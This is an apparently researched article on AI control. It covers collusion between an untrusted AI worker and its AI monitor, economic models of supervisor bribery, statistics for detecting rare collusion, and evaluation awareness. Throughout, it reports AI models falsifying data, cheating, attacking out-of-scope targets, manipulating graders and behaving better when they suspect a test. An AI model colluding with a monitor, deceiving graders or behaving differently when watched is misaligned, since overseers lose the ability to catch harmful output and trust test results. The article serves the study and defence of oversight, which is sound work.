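# Collusion between AI systems and their AI monitors: the red-team threat and the blue-team defences

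## What the experiments test and how they are scored

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can get useful work out of an AI system they do not trust. Researchers assume the system is trying to do harm and look for checks that would stop it from doing serious harm. Much of the work consists of experiments in which one AI system does a batch of tasks and a second reads and rates the results. One group of people tries to get something harmful through, and another group tries to stop it.

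The worker is the system that does the tasks, and the monitor is the system that rates how suspicious, or how good, each result looks. The red team is the group of people who play the attacker. They choose how the worker misbehaves and, in the hardest version of the test, how the monitor misbehaves too. The blue team plays the defender. It chooses the checks and how to respond when one raises an alarm, such as having a person or another trusted source audit the output, or having a different model redo the task.

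An untrusted model is one that might be working against its developers, so nobody can take its reports at face value, though many untrusted models may be harmless. A trusted model is one whose developers are confident that it is not working against them, often because it is too weak to do so with much success. Researchers can run these tests without believing that any present-day model is working against its developers.

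### Why developers use AI monitors

The main reason to use AI monitors is that people are too slow and too few. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human review essential in some safety-critical uses but often impractical, because many decisions come too fast for a person to follow. People also make mistakes and tend to trust automated systems too much. The problem is worse with agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names agents' speed and the complexity of their surroundings as obstacles to oversight.

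Anthropic described its own monitoring in some detail in a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Inside the company, an automatic monitor read at least a tenth of the prompts that most users sent to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude also reviewed new code before it entered shared codebases, but it could not block anything, and a human had to review the code too. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key parts of training and testing, a serious effort that still covered far less than a monitor reads.

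METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the kind of behaviour that monitors are meant to catch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact material and could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, so the conclusion depends partly on what they were willing to share.

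Anthropic's own estimate has risen since then. In February it put the risk that its model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

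A monitor has to understand the work it reads, so developers want capable ones. A weak model may miss a flaw in a program that it could never have written. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR gave agents a second task alongside their main one and asked another model to flag any agent that was pursuing something extra. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. Similarly, Anthropic's monitors built on Claude Opus 4.5 were more effective than its earlier ones built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

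This is where the trouble starts. A developer will usually want its most capable model to do the work. Every other model it owns is then weaker than the worker, and the only in-house monitor of equal ability is a second copy of the worker. Anthropic was one step away from that position in February, with Claude Opus 4.5 monitoring the use of its successor. But whatever made the developer doubt the worker applies just as much to a copy, which has the same training behind it and the same aims, if it has aims. The developer can pick a monitor it trusts and accept that it will miss things, or pick one that could catch them and wonder whether it will report them. (A rival company's model might be as strong and have a different history, at the price of showing a competitor one's internal work.)

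*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the unverified alignment of the overseeing AI as a core research gap. It argues that the rapid spread of AI oversight inside AI companies makes this gap more serious, since the people in charge may struggle to understand whether their own system of checks works.

### What counts as collusion

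Collusion has no universal definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes it in general terms as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. In a control experiment, the parties are the worker and the monitor, and the cooperation is at the expense of the people who rely on the monitor. For example, the two collude if the worker puts a security hole into a program and the monitor recognises the hole but rates the program as harmless.

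Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI systems. Two systems can behave in coordinated ways because one sent the other a message, perhaps in a form no human would recognise as communication, or because a common cause, such as shared training, shaped both.

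They also point to a difference in motive between AI systems and the classic colluders, rival firms, which would each have reason to compete if their arrangement broke down. Two AI systems may have the same objective from the start, with no rivalry to overcome and no bargain that could fail. Many safety schemes depend on the systems having different objectives, and collusion undermines those schemes at once.

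Researchers disagree about how hard collusion would be to prevent. Hammond and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2022 that developers could avoid it fairly easily by restricting what the systems can say to each other and by varying their architectures, training data and objectives. They reply that very few studies have checked whether the proposed safety schemes resist collusion.

Anthropic relies partly on the first of Drexler's measures. It considers Claude Opus 4.6 unlikely to be able to pass complicated plans to other copies of itself, because the available channels carry plain text that employees or automatic monitors read. This is a decent argument against collusion by message, but a much weaker one against two copies that reach the same decision separately. A monitor also doesn't need a complicated plan to rate a bad program highly.

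Three other things can produce the same good mark without any cooperation, and people mix them up with collusion easily.

One is shared error, where the monitor passes the flawed program because it has the same blind spot as the worker. Two models have correlated errors when they share mistakes more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same training might collude or might just fail together. Training can also create a new blind spot. Casper and Mindermann warn that monitors may become less reliable when developers use the monitors' ratings to train the worker, since the worker can learn whatever the ratings reward. Anthropic writes that it avoided training Claude Opus 4.6 directly to look good to its monitors, though language models with different prompts did grade it on ordinary tasks during training.

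A monitor can also notice something odd but score it too leniently, perhaps because it is lenient with all work or because it favours work it takes to be its own (a tendency researchers call self-attribution bias).

Finally, the worker may fool an honest monitor. In one small experiment, Hammond and colleagues found that a model sometimes tried, without being told to, to manipulate the model that scored it. The scoring model was not colluding with it.

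Blind spots, leniency and collusion should be distinguished because they need different fixes. A monitor from a different model family may fix a shared blind spot, and a stricter threshold may fix leniency. Neither fix can be relied on against a monitor that could have reported the flaw and chose not to. A blind spot persists whether or not the monitor is being watched, but a colluding monitor might behave well whenever it suspects a test.

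Anthropic's case that collusion had not distorted its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how tangled the evidence gets in practice. The company had used Claude models extensively as graders and monitors of Claude, and it acknowledged that they could in principle have cooperated to hide signs of misalignment. It thought this unlikely, on three grounds:

- Researchers read transcripts by hand. They chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that do not depend on a model's score. They did not find many important misses, or any warning sign of deliberate tampering with scores.
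- In a small number of staged scenarios, a model acted as monitor over another instance of itself and had some reason to overlook bad behaviour. Nothing concerning turned up.
- When models graded work that they knew to be their own, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively no preference for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest preference where the judgement was ambiguous.

Reading transcripts by hand is the best of the three methods because it does not rely on a Claude model. But reading a sample is a poor way to find rare behaviour, and the researchers read only a handful of transcripts from one of the sabotage tests. The staged scenarios come closest to testing collusion directly, but most of the grading was done by Claude Opus 4.5, which is closely related to the models being tested. The last test measures leniency, and a model could get a perfect score on it and still protect a copy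 of itself when more was at stake.

### The two settings and the findings in outline

Earlier control experiments used programming tasks, in which the worker may submit code with a hidden flaw. Later ones used longer tasks in which an agent runs shell commands (typed instructions that operate a computer).

Red teams found that monitors are imperfect and do worst against attacks designed to defeat them. Bengio and colleagues report the same weakness in monitoring generally, as do Casper and Mindermann. Blue teams responded by layering several checks, including combinations of human reviewers and weaker models that the teams had more reason to trust. Stronger safeguards can reduce performance. The field is still young, and Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that few shared measures existed for comparing safeguards over time.

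### Safety and usefulness

Two numbers summarise such a test. Safety is the chance that the checks catch harmful output before it does damage. Usefulness is how much of the worker's task performance remains once the checks are in place. Either is easy to maximise alone. A blue team can get perfect safety by discarding everything the worker produces, which leaves no usefulness, or keep all the usefulness by checking nothing, which leaves no protection. The main interest is therefore in how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other.

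In an invented example, a worker produces 1,000 outputs, one of which is harmful. Without intervention, the worker solves 90% of its tasks. The blue team has a weaker, trusted model that solves 50%, and it uses this model to redo any output that the monitor flags. The trusted model never produces anything harmful, so redoing the harmful output counts as catching it. The blue team can replace at most 20 outputs, and it replaces the 20 that the monitor rates most suspicious.

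Assume first that the monitor is honest and fairly good, so that 80% of the time its top 20 include the harmful output. Safety is then 80%. The worker's remaining 980 outputs yield 882 solved tasks on average and the 20 replacements yield 10, so usefulness is 892 out of 1,000, or 89.2%, compared with 90% for the worker unchecked. Usefulness can also be expressed as a fraction of the worker's own performance, which gives 99.1%. Each replacement loses only 0.4 of a solved task on average, so this protection reduces usefulness very little.

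If the monitor colludes, it can identify the harmful output, so it leaves that output out of the top 20 and fills the list with harmless outputs. Safety falls to 0%, but usefulness is still 89.2% because the blue team still replaces 20 outputs.

The blue team could also replace outputs at random, without a monitor. If it replaces 200, it has a 20% chance of catching the harmful one. The worker's remaining 800 outputs solve 720 tasks and the replacements solve 100, so usefulness drops to 82%.

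| What the blue team does | Outputs replaced | Safety | Usefulness (tasks solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 90.0% |
| Follows an honest monitor | 20 | 80% | 89.2% |
| Follows a colluding monitor | 20 | 0% | 89.2% |
| Picks at random | 20 | 2% | 89.2% |
| Picks at random | 200 | 20% | 82.0% |
| Picks at random | 800 | 80% | 58.0% |

The second and third rows show the central problem, because they look the same to the blue team. In both, the monitor raises 20 alarms, the trusted model redoes 20 tasks and the usefulness figure is identical. Only the safety figure differs. The blue team can compute that figure in an experiment because the red team knows where it put the harmful output, but in ordinary use nobody knows where the harmful output is.

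A colluding monitor is also slightly worse than no monitor, because replacing 20 outputs at random would have caught the harmful one one time in fifty. But without a monitor, the blue team would have to replace 800 outputs at random to match the honest monitor's 80% catch rate, and would lose more than a third of the solved tasks.

Mixing the two methods looks better than either extreme. If the blue team replaces the monitor's top 20 outputs and another 180 at random from the rest, usefulness is 82%, the same as for 200 random replacements. Safety is about 84% if the monitor is honest. If it colludes, the random draw still catches the harmful output about 18% of the time. Compared with picking all 200 at random, the mix loses less than two points of safety when the monitor colludes and gains over 60 when it is honest.

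The scores don't measure motive. A monitor that always ranks the harmful output low because it shares the worker's blind spot gets the same 0% as one that colludes. A test with a fixed quota can also miss leniency. If a monitor lowers its suspicion of every output equally, the ranking, the top 20 and the safety score don't change. The same monitor would do badly if the blue team instead replaced every output above a fixed level of suspicion, because fewer outputs would reach that level.

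In a control experiment the red team chooses the row, so the blue team has to plan for a colluding monitor, however improbable. A developer deciding what to deploy might prefer an average. If it thought the monitor had a one in ten chance of colluding, it would expect 72% safety from the 20 replacements, but that average includes a case with no protection at all. How much weight that case deserves depends on how likely collusion is, which the scores don't measure.

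Much of the monitoring that Anthropic described happens after the event, not "before it does damage" as in the example. The company argued that this is often good enough, because most routes to a catastrophe would probably take at least a few days to become irreversible, and because a handful of clear sabotage attempts could be enough to make it withdraw or heavily modify the model. But Anthropic had tested its automatic monitors only in part and had not evaluated the whole chain from first alarm to final response, so it had no measured equivalent of the 80% in the example.

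## Economic theory of collusion between supervisor and worker

Whether a monitor covers for a worker depends partly on what each of them gains by it. Economists have studied this in firms and governments, where the monitor is a manager, an auditor or a regulator. Jean Tirole began this line of work in 1986 with a model of three parties. A principal wants a job done, an agent (the worker in a control experiment) does it, and a supervisor (the monitor) finds out something about the agent and reports it to the principal.

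### Tirole's model and the price of a report

*Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) summarises a simpler version that Tirole published in 1992. The worker's cost of doing the job is either low or high, and the principal doesn't know which. The principal wants the job done in either case, so without more information it has to offer enough to cover the high cost. A low-cost worker then keeps the difference between the two costs, D.

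The supervisor is useful because she sometimes finds proof that the cost is low. If it is high, she finds nothing. The worker knows his own cost and also knows what she has found. Events then run in this order:

1. The principal offers both of them a contract that fixes what each will get for each possible report.
2. The supervisor proposes a side deal to the worker, in which she claims to have found nothing and he pays her.
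3. She reports, he does the job and the principal pays.

If the supervisor reports the low cost, the principal pays the worker only that much, and the worker loses D. He would therefore pay her up to D to stay silent. But a secret payment is usually worth less to her than it costs him, because they have to disguise it or because he pays in favours that she values less than cash. If only a fraction k of its value reaches her, the most she can get for silence is kD. The principal must therefore reward a report with at least kD, which is the collusion-proofness condition.

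With D = 100 and k = 0.6, the reward is 60. The principal saves 100 on the worker's pay, gives 60 of it to the supervisor and keeps 40. The worker can't outbid this, because getting more than 60 to her would cost him more than 100, and her silence is only worth 100 to him. So the worker pays no bribe, and the possibility of collusion costs the principal the 60 it pays the supervisor.

The average cost per job depends on how often the supervisor finds proof. Suppose the low cost is 200 and the high cost is 300, half of all jobs are low-cost, and she finds proof in 80% of those.

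| Supervisor | Reward per report | Principal keeps per report | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 300 |
| Honest | 0 | 100 | 260 |
| Corruptible, k = 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 284 |
| Corruptible, k = 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 296 |
| Corruptible, k = 1 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

When bribes arrive whole, the principal might as well have no supervisor. Everything she saves it, she has to receive.

The model assumes that the side deal holds, although no court would enforce it and in practice it would have to rely on trust, returned favours or a long relationship. Colluders may also have no money to pay each other. Leppämäki (2025), in *Non-Monetary Collusion, Optimal Use of Information and Task Assignments*, studies collusion that consists only of swapped favours. Such collusion arises when the supervisor and worker report on each other, but not when only the supervisor reports, because the worker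 then has no favour to return. When both report, the principal can do better by ignoring some of the available information, or by hiring someone only to monitor, if that is cheap enough.

### Evidence that people can hide and evidence that they can forge

In the version above, the supervisor's evidence is hard, meaning she can hide it but not forge it. Soft information is a claim that nobody else can verify. Baliga takes examples from Melville Dalton's 1959 study of managers at an industrial plant. In one, the solution in a series of vats was about three times its ideal strength and flowed at twice the expected rate. The chemists who sampled it every day nevertheless reported every reading as on target, using "graphite analysis", which meant writing down false readings in pencil.

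With soft information, the simple reward no longer works. If the principal pays 60 for every report of a low cost, a supervisor who has found nothing can invent one and collect. Baliga's solution is to ask the supervisor and the worker at the same time, since the worker knows what she has found. If both say that the cost is low, the principal pays the worker the low cost and the supervisor kD. If both say that she found nothing, the worker gets the high cost and she gets nothing. If they disagree, neither gets anything. The supervisor can't profit from an invented report because the worker would contradict it. The worker also gains nothing by persuading her to join him in falsely saying that she found nothing, because he would have to spend all of D to match her reward. The principal's average cost is the same as with hard evidence.

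Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* finds that this equivalence holds only when the supervisor sees either the truth or nothing. If her signal can be wrong, the principal does better with hard evidence. The cross-check still relies on bribes losing value when they are transferred.

The result is stronger when the supervisor monitors the worker's effort instead of his private cost. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) models this case and finds that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra as long as the evidence is hard. *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 1997) had found that it imposed an extra cost only when the information was soft.

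A simplified contract gives the idea. Suppose the principal pays a bonus only when the supervisor produces proof that the worker worked. A shirker can't buy that proof, because nobody can forge it, and he has no use for her silence, because silence earns no bonus either. In Tirole's model the worker profits from silence, so he is willing to pay for it. (The supervisor could still demand money from an honest worker before she shows the proof, but that is extortion and needs its own remedy.)

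*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000) also finds that checking more often helps only if the supervisor and the worker can falsify the evidence. When the evidence is hard, meaning that they cannot falsify it, the employer should spend its monitoring budget on making checks more accurate rather than more frequent.

### What the colluders don't know about each other

The fraction k is a rather arbitrary basis for a theory, since the modeller picks it. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) instead assume that side payments are transferred without loss. The obstacle to collusion in their model is the supervisor's incomplete information about the worker.

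In their model, the worker knows his cost but the supervisor has only a noisy signal of it, so she must propose a side deal without knowing how much a false report is worth to him. In an invented example, a false report is worth 100 to half of all workers and 20 to the other half. If the supervisor could tell them apart, she would charge each the full amount and make 60 on average. Because she can't, she has to set a single price. Every worker would accept a price of 20, earning her 20, while only half would accept 100, earning her 50 on average. She asks for 100, so half of the deals that could have benefited both sides never happen, and the principal has fewer side deals to outbid.

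If the supervisor knows the worker's cost, this obstacle disappears and the two act as a single party against the principal. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that soft reports are then useless to the principal. A better-informed supervisor can therefore be worse. The principal gains nothing from a supervisor whose clue is either pure noise or perfect, so the best accuracy lies in between. When the clue is already nearly perfect, extra accuracy helps the supervisor strike the side deal more than it helps the principal control the worker.

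The supervisor's attitude to risk also matters. If she is indifferent to risk, the principal can deter collusion at no extra cost by offering her bonuses in some cases and deductions in others that cancel out on average. The more she dislikes risk, the more the principal must pay her to accept this uncertainty, and if she is infinitely averse to risk, her information is again worthless.

### Paying the supervisor to report the side deal

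*Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) drops the assumption that side deals always hold. In its model, the supervisor can break a side deal but suffers a loss if she does, such as the loss of her reputation among people who make such deals. The principal adds a clause to her contract that compensates her for this loss if she reports the deal.

In this model, the worker is either more or less productive, and the supervisor has a noisy signal of which. Only a more productive worker gains from a report that understates his productivity, so offering a bribe reveals that he is more productive. The supervisor can take the bribe, which he pays up front, and then tell the principal what she has learned. The clause compensates her for what she loses by breaking the deal, while the worker loses the extra pay he was trying to protect. A worker who foresees this never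 offers a bribe, so the clause is never paid out and costs the principal nothing.

A fine for wrong accusations stops the supervisor from claiming the reward on a guess. Suppose she must be paid 60 to break a deal with the worker and, without inside knowledge, thinks there is a 60% chance that the worker is the more productive type. A fine of 90 then makes a guess worth nothing on average, because 0.6 × 60 equals 0.4 × 90.

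The clause stops working when the supervisor knows the worker's productivity from the start, because she learns nothing new from an offer and could claim the money without any deal. Felli and Hortala-Vallve find that preventing collusion is free as long as her signal leaves any doubt, however slight, and becomes costly only when she is certain.

The clause also lets the supervisor blackmail the worker by threatening to report a deal that never existed. A less productive worker stands to lose more, so he pays her. A more productive one refuses, and she learns from his refusal that she can safely carry out the threat. The remedy is to let the worker report the blackmail, and to cut the supervisor's pay to slightly below her normal salary when he does.

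In theory, this prevents both collusion and blackmail at no cost, but it depends on strong assumptions. The principal must know exactly how much the supervisor would lose by breaking a deal. At several points, a party who is indifferent between two options must also choose the one the principal prefers.

### When the supervisor is often wrong

In the models above, the principal always wants an honest report. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, found a case in which the principal does better by allowing some dishonest reports.

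Two workers share a task that is certain to succeed if both of them work. With some probability the supervisor sees correctly who worked. Otherwise she receives one of four verdicts at random: both worked, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. A worker whose verdict says he shirked can pay her to change it. The principal has three options. It can ignore her and pay the workers based only on whether the task succeeds. It can outbid every bribe by giving her the wage of each worker she reports as shirking. Or it can pay the workers according to her verdicts and let a worker with a bad verdict buy a good one for a share of his wage.

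The table applies their formulas to an invented case. Effort costs each worker 70, the task still succeeds 30% of the time if only one works, and a bribe takes half the wage. Each entry is the total the principal pays to get both to work.

| Chance that the supervisor sees the truth | Ignore her | Outbid all bribes | Tolerate some bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 257 | 205 |
| 50% | 200 | 207 | 191 |
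| 90% | 200 | 150 | 169 |

With these numbers, tolerance is the cheapest option when she sees the truth between about 37% and 64% of the time.

The reason is false alarms. Each contract in the table pays enough to make both workers work, so every bad verdict the supervisor reaches is a mistake. If the principal insists on honest reports, workers lose wages to the supervisor's mistakes and need higher wages to make the effort worthwhile. A bribe lets a wrongly accused worker keep part of his wage. But a bribe would also let a real shirker keep part of his wage, which weakens the incentive to work. This effect matters more as the supervisor becomes more accurate.

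The result needs at least two workers. With only one, or with two who act as one, Che and colleagues find that the principal should either prevent collusion or ignore the supervisor. They also find that a cross-check between workers, like Baliga's, could be cheaper than tolerating collusion, though they doubt that workers on complicated tasks know enough about each other's work. They would still prefer a better supervisor. This is consistent with the finding that accuracy can hurt, because in their model the supervisor and the workers all see the verdict being sold, so a more accurate verdict doesn't make the bargain any easier.

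For a blue team, the useful part is the attention to the harm false alarms do. In the earlier example, where one of 1,000 outputs was harmful, at least 19 of the monitor's 20 alarms were false. A monitor that quietly dropped some of those false alarms would raise usefulness a little and might look better for it. But a principal in the economic model who misses a shirker risks one failed task, while a blue team that misses a harmful output may face serious damage. The blue team would do better to limit the harm from false alarms, for instance by having a trusted model redo the task, than to let an untrusted monitor choose which alarms to drop.

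### What changes when both are copies of one model

Suppose now that the supervisor and the worker are two copies of an untrusted model that share a goal. The worker no longer needs to bribe the supervisor. Tirole's supervisor gains from the worker's success only if he pays her, whereas a copy with the same goal benefits whenever the harmful output gets through. Since no bribe changes hands, no value is lost in the transfer. If the worker values that outcome at 100, so does the supervisor, and the reward needed to induce an honest report is 100 instead of 60. The copies also don't need a way to enforce a deal because, as Hammond and colleagues noted, they have no bargain that could fail.

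The reward for not colluding must also be something the monitor wants. Experiments with human auditors can test monetary rewards because people reliably value money. A developer could offer a model more computing time or a promise to respect some of its preferences, but this deters collusion only if the model values the offer more than the outcome it would give up. High scores during training, by contrast, shape how a model tends to behave whether or not it wants them.

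Private information helps the blue team less than it helps Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' principal, because two copies have the same training and the monitor may have a good idea of what the worker wants and would do. The reporting clause also helps little, because copies that never negotiate make no offer for the monitor to report. That leaves the blue team with an ordinary reward for pointing out the flaw. However, in the economic models the colluders are assumed to be able to agree on a plan, while two copies that can't communicate would each have to arrive at it alone.

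Copies, however, see only their own instructions and the material that people give them. If the blue team sometimes submits flawed work that the worker didn't write, the monitor may not know whether staying silent would help a partner or fail a test. This restores some of the uncertainty that makes side deals hard, provided that the monitor can't recognise the worker's style.

The distinction between hard and soft information applies well to AI monitors. A suspicion score is soft, because nobody can tell whether a 2 out of 10 is sincere without checking the work independently. An input that makes a program leak a password is hard, because anyone can verify it by running the program. A colluding monitor can still withhold such an input. But if the blue team uses several monitors, a single honest one that finds the input can expose the leak, however many others rate the program as harmless.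 If the monitors gave only scores, the others could outvote it.

As a counterpart to the bonus for proof of work, a blue team could accept only outputs that come with positive evidence of harmlessness, such as a proof that a simple program can check. The worker would then gain nothing from the monitor's silence. This is probably the theory's most robust answer to collusion, but it covers few tasks because people can rarely define "harmless" precisely enough for a proof.

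The original theory fits better when the two models have different goals, as a worker and a monitor from different developers might. To collude, they would need something to trade, and if people read all their messages, the easiest thing to trade may be a lenient review. A company that lets two models review each other's code gives them the opportunity to make that trade. Leppämäki's advice applies directly to this case, because if one model only works and the other only monitors, the worker has no review to give in return.

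## How much testing can rule out rare collusion

Economic theory can explain when a monitor would gain by covering for a worker, but it can't show whether a particular pair of models does so. The obvious test is to have the worker submit something harmful many times and count how often the monitor covers for it. A handful of runs will expose a monitor that always colludes, but a pair that colludes rarely is much harder to catch because it usually behaves exactly like an honest one.

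### What a clean record proves

Suppose the monitor colludes in a fraction p of runs and the tester does n runs. Each run is free of collusion with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another, all n are free of collusion with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case of collusion is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

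If an AI system and its monitor collude in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 26% chance of showing even one case. Over a million deployed tasks that offered the same opportunity, they would collude about 1,000 times.

A tester who sees no collusion in n runs needs to work out how high the collusion rate p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

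| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Collusions per million tasks at that rate | Chance of exposing a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | over 99.9% |

A bound of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The probability that the pair is safe depends partly on what the developer believed before testing, so the 95% does not measure it. Suppose the developer thought there was a 10% chance that the pair colludes at a rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, and a 90% chance that it never does. After 300 clean runs, the 10% should fall only to about 7.6%, and after 3,000, to about 0.5%.

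OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that shows how small samples can miss rare misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. At that rate, if Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

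Even a low rate of cheating matters when agents do a lot of work. Gray Swan, a security company that measures how often agents cheat on tasks, wants the rate to be very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

All of these calculations rest on the optimistic assumption that the tester can recognise collusion when it happens. If an honest monitor misses 20% of planted flaws, 300 runs will produce about 60 misses, give or take 7 by chance. A collusion rate of 1 in 1,000 adds 0.3 of a miss, which is too small to detect in the total. The tester can use flaws so blatant that an honest monitor would almost never miss them, but such flaws are also an obvious sign of a test.

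Automatic graders can also miss bad runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted cheating attempts in cybersecurity tests. The institute treated its figures as lower bounds because the AI that read the transcripts may have missed some attempts. If a grader catches only half of the bad runs, 300 apparently clean runs provide about as much evidence as 150 clean runs checked by a grader that misses none.

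### Runs that repeat one another

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and test runs often aren't. Suppose the pair always colludes in one scenario out of every 1,000 and never in the rest. Testing 300 scenarios picked at random gives the 26% chance of seeing collusion calculated above, but picking one scenario at random and running it 300 times gives only a 0.1% chance. Either test could produce 300 clean runs, so the number of clean runs alone doesn't show how likely the test was to catch collusion.

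Real behaviour is rarely so all-or-nothing, but small changes to a scenario can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who had done only 300 runs, all with the stricter wording, would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no such attacks.

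Apollo's labelling task shows the same thing. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate, less than a tenth of the 0.17% that Apollo had measured without the explanation. A developer can rely on this bound for that wording but can infer little from it about other wordings. When testing for rare collusion, testers should generally try a new scenario rather than repeat an old one.

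### Tests that a model can recognise

Even 300 different scenarios will miss collusion if they all lack something that triggers it in real work, or contain something that prevents it. The most worrying case is a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, points out that it can distort results in both directions: a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

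Suppose a colluding monitor recognises nine tests in ten and reports honestly in all of those. Only about 30 of 300 runs can then expose it, so a clean record can rule out only collusion rates above about 10%, instead of those above 1%. If the monitor recognises every test, further runs provide no evidence about whether it colludes.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Given this awareness and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation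 in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that another outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the test.

Suspicion alone would not be so bad. A monitor that suspected a test everywhere, in real work too, would have reason to behave everywhere. What hurts is a difference between the two settings, and there is one. OpenAI replayed real tasks from its own staff with simulated tool responses, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases. In the original traffic the figure was 0.76%. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so the comparison is rough, and OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a judge model tried to tell the replay from the original and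 picked the replay as real 42.6% of the time. (A perfect replay would score 50%.)

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

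The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain the result. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In another experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample.

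This is a problem for tests of collusion, because their purpose may be easy to guess. A program with an obvious security hole, written by a copy of the monitor, is a fairly good clue that the monitor is being tested for collusion.

At least one newer model does seem to behave differently when merely told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The finding comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

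Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test can miss runs in which it suspects one without saying so. OpenAI used a similar filter on its replayed tasks, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put its suspicions into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, though not perfectly. Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

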